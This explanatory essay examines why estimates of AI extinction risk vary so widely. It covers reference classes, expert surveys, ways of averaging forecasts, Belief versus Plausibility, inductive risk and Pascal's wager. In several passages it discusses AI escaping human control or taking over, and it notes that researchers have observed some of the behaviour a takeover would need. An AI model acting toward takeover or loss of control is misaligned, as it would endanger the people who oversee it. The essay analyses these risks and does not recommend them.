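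The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that researchers could instead count small AI disasters and extrapolate, as astronomers do with asteroids. Too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current technology, not the future systems that people worry about. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave researchers another incident to study, but nobody knows how the frequency of such incidents relates to the frequency of catastrophes, whereas small and large asteroids obey the same physics.

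The second premise is therefore correct. Tests of present systems can't confirm that a catastrophe is coming, but they can weaken a step in the argument that one is. If researchers found a way to give AI systems the intended goals, and it kept working as the systems became more capable, the second step would look much less likely.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment.

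A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the problem is one of degree. In 2015, for example, a Greek exit from the euro looked unique, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like any past event.

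The existing theories are also weak. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and make assumptions about how much a brain uses. Even if these assumptions are right, they do not show whether people would lose control of the AI.

Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These differences remained after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might engage in, without quantitative models.

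A good record would normally be a reason to trust one forecaster over another, but someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a record is very weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything and report it, except that one of them never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Her mistake affects only about one forecast in a hundred and makes her score slightly worse each time. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would therefore take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

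Under one of these rules, by contrast, a forecaster who answers 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher number.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think surveys shouldn't treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future. They cite sociological work that predicts the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. A survey that asks only for a percentage doesn't show how uncertain the researchers are.

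### What defenders of the estimates reply

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast of their own. They advise governments not to restrict AI development and write that such restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if such forecasts are unreliable. He was happy to agree with their recommendation of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

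Englander's objection is strong, because unreliable estimates don't support a low number any better than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, since a government owes the public an explanation. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the risk, and societies don't apply it everywhere. For example, a company usually has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

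The argument about forecasting records also doesn't explain why we can't choose between 1% and 25%. The forecaster who never goes below 1% is wrong only about rarer events, so her case shows only why a record can't distinguish a true 1% from one in a million. Someone who gave 25% to hundreds of events that almost never happened would soon have a terrible score. We can't score forecasts of AI catastrophe this way because nobody has hundreds of events similar enough to it.

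Another reply is that governments can't avoid making estimates. An official who ignores a risk because it is "negligible" has also made an estimate, just without a number. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the number helps. They give the example of Lina Khan, who, while leading the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call themselves optimists only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, readers can see how much she disagreed with them, which they couldn't have seen if she had only said that the risk was small.

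Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND accept much of the criticism in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), agreeing that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its accuracy. But they point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners look for events that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which events are plausible, and much of the expert disagreement about extinction from AI is over whether it is plausible.

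### Combining 0.1% and 30%

An official who hears very different estimates may want to turn them into one number. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 30%. The simple average is

(0.1% + 30%) ÷ 2 = about 15%.

Another common method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two experts' odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, and 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

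√(0.001 × 0.43) = about 0.021.

Odds of 0.021 correspond to a probability of 0.021 ÷ 1.021, or about 2%. The same two opinions therefore give 15% or 2%, depending on the method.

The simple average makes sense if one expert is right and you have no idea which, as the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The essay also notes that the geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others, the geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

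An advantage of geometric averaging is that it handles new evidence consistently. If a test result triples both experts' odds, the geometric mean of their odds also triples, so it doesn't matter whether you combine the opinions before or after the test. The simple average would give 35% if you combined them before the test and 28% if you combined them afterwards. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) concludes that simple averaging can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to reflect the evidence. It recommends geometric averaging when experts share the same information, and multiplying their probabilities when each has private information.

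Multiplying can give an answer outside the range of the experts' opinions. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence lead each of them to 25%. Each piece of evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, so together they are 9 to 1 against it, and the combined probability should be 10%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Surveys of AI researchers record the probabilities they ended up with but not the ones they started from.

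All of these assumptions fit AI experts to some extent. They read many of the same published experiments, which favours geometric averaging. Staff at AI companies also have private information, which favours multiplying. Some of the disagreement is between worldviews, perhaps only one of which is right, and that favours the simple average.

The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of method. If ten experts each answer either 0.1% or 30%, the results are:

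| Panel | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 30% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Five at 0.1%, five at 30% | 15% | 2% |
| One at 0.1%, nine at 30% | 27% | 19% |

Extreme answers can also greatly change the geometric mean of the odds. If the sceptic in the first example had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the simple average would still be 15%, but the geometric mean would drop from 2% to 0.07%. A single answer of 0% brings the geometric mean to zero. It can't be calculated for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where answers ran from 0% to 100%.

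Experience with other forecasts doesn't settle the matter. Readers who commented on the essay reported that taking the geometric mean of the odds has beaten simple averaging on the forecasting site Metaculus. But people can check the answers to Metaculus questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting records apply to averaging methods as well as to forecasters.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), write that no single method of combining opinions works for every occasion, and discuss reporting a range instead. For the two experts, the range would be 0.1% to 30%. The methods give similar answers when experts mostly agree, but when experts are as divided as they are on AI, a single number depends heavily on the choice of method, which has nothing to do with AI.

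### Weak evidence of danger is not evidence of safety

The fourth premise is that the warning about AI deserves less weight because the evidence for it is weaker. This could mean that people should be less sure of any particular estimate of the risk, which is correct, or that they should lower their estimate, which doesn't follow.

Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so you can be 1/6, or 17%, confident of rolling one. But that doesn't make you 83% confident of *not* rolling a star, because the three sides you haven't seen might all have stars. Only the two blank sides count against it. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, and the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6, Plausibility.

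A person might therefore give a low probability of AI catastrophe because she has good evidence that it won't happen, or because she has seen little evidence either way. Lohn shows that this difference could greatly change the result of combining experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no opinion about the remaining 85% and 80%, the chance that neither has good grounds for expecting a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule gives a combined figure of only 4%.

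Lohn uses the same idea to reinterpret the 2023 debate project, in which the two groups' estimates differed 250-fold. Both groups could have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the difference, since the groups also relied on different arguments. He suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that their answers would also be attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that his methods for combining them sometimes give strange results.

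#### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the disagreement should worry people, and they take it as a sign that the field is technically immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book, they contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They say roughly 100 out of 100 of the project's scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war presented a substantial risk of catastrophe. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger, while Yann LeCun dismisses it.

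They accept that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, nobody had to worry that they would build a nuclear weapon, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. They argue that AI is different because companies grow it by training and don't understand what happens inside it. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without knowing how they worked. If some of those physicists warned of deadly radiation and others called the warning ridiculous, the disagreement would not be a reason to keep growing the bombs.

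The claim about the Manhattan Project is a guess, but it is plausible, and it is another example of agreement about a catastrophe that nobody has seen. The physicists had a theory of how the weapon worked, and by August 1945 it had destroyed two cities. The comparison with nuclear war is also a little unfair, because war was an obvious use of what they were building. AI experts would probably agree much more about the harm people could do by using AI as a weapon than about whether AI will escape human control.

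Yudkowsky and Soares are right that engineers can build something powerful before they understand it, and that disagreement in that case doesn't prove it is safe. But the comparison with growing bombs depends on a more capable AI being like a larger explosion, which many sceptics dispute.

Immaturity also makes confident predictions of doom harder to defend. If nobody understands how these systems work, it is odd to be nearly certain that a superhuman one would kill everyone. Ignorance can sometimes justify confidence, as when a burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination is fairly sure his first guess will fail because he knows that almost every combination is wrong. Likewise, if only a tiny share of the goals an AI might end up with are compatible with human survival, ignorance of how training works would be a reason to expect disaster. But researchers have no comparable count of possible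 goals, and they don't know how strongly training favours the harmless ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and tell readers to judge the arguments on each side for themselves.

### How much proof action requires

Even a well-founded probability would not be enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what happens if people are wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive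 risk.

Rudner considered the objection that scientists could report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct, and evidence can't make that claim certain either.

Austin Bradford Hill, who had run the early smoking studies with Richard Doll, applied similar reasoning to public health in a 1965 lecture. He thought slight evidence could be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. He added that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore what is known or to put off the action that knowledge seems to demand.

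Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the precaution prevents an average of 500 × p units of harm. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than this, so p has to be greater than the cost divided by 500.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the risk is above | For the expert at 0.1% | For the expert at 30% |
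|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| 25 units | 5% | No | Yes |
| 200 units | 40% | No | No |

These two experts disagree 300-fold about the risk but agree about the cheapest precaution and the most expensive one. They disagree only about the one in the middle. Whether their combined estimate would justify that precaution depends on how it is calculated, because one method gives 15%, which is above the threshold, and another gives 2%, which is below it. A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter makes the related point that people only really care about p(doom) as it relates to specific decisions.

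The example assumes that someone knows how well the precaution works. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Measuring what a policy adds is especially difficult for AI because there is no clear starting point. An asteroid's path stays the same if people do nothing, whereas AI companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

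### Harms so large that they dominate every decision

If the catastrophe in the example did a million units of harm instead of 1,000, even the expert who put its probability at 0.1% would accept a precaution that did 200 units of harm. If the harm is infinite, any precaution is worth taking at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. They say some people in AI safety come close to this argument when they count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss.

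Richards and colleagues think the wager leads to conclusions that most AI researchers would reject, such as bombing data centres or banning the chips that AI runs on. They also point out that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is unlikely. The asteroid example only partly supports them, because scientists have good evidence that a strike is unlikely, whereas experts disagree about whether there is any such evidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

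The Pascal's wager objection is strongest against arguments that rely on infinite harms and minute probabilities. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about 8 expected deaths, which would not outweigh every other concern. A 1% chance amounts to 83 million. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a real 1% risk of losing billions of lives would justify drastic measures, but they object that nobody has shown the risk to be 1%. People routinely insure their homes against disasters less likely than that, so someone with good reasons for a 1% estimate is not making Pascal's wager.

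Enormous harms can also appear on both sides of a decision. Slowing AI down could conceivably prevent the discovery of a cure for a future plague that kills billions. If imagining a disaster were enough to make it count, this one would weigh against slowing AI down as much as an AI takeover weighs in favour, and the calculation would give no answer. People therefore need a standard for which disasters to take seriously. The possibility of an AI takeover has more evidence behind it than that of an alien landing, because researchers have observed some of the behaviour a takeover would require, but they have not observed a system that could carry one out.

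Governments can also decide in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This lets a government put off the costliest measures without waiting for experts to agree. But some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, and if they are right, there may be little time to act after either of these things happens.
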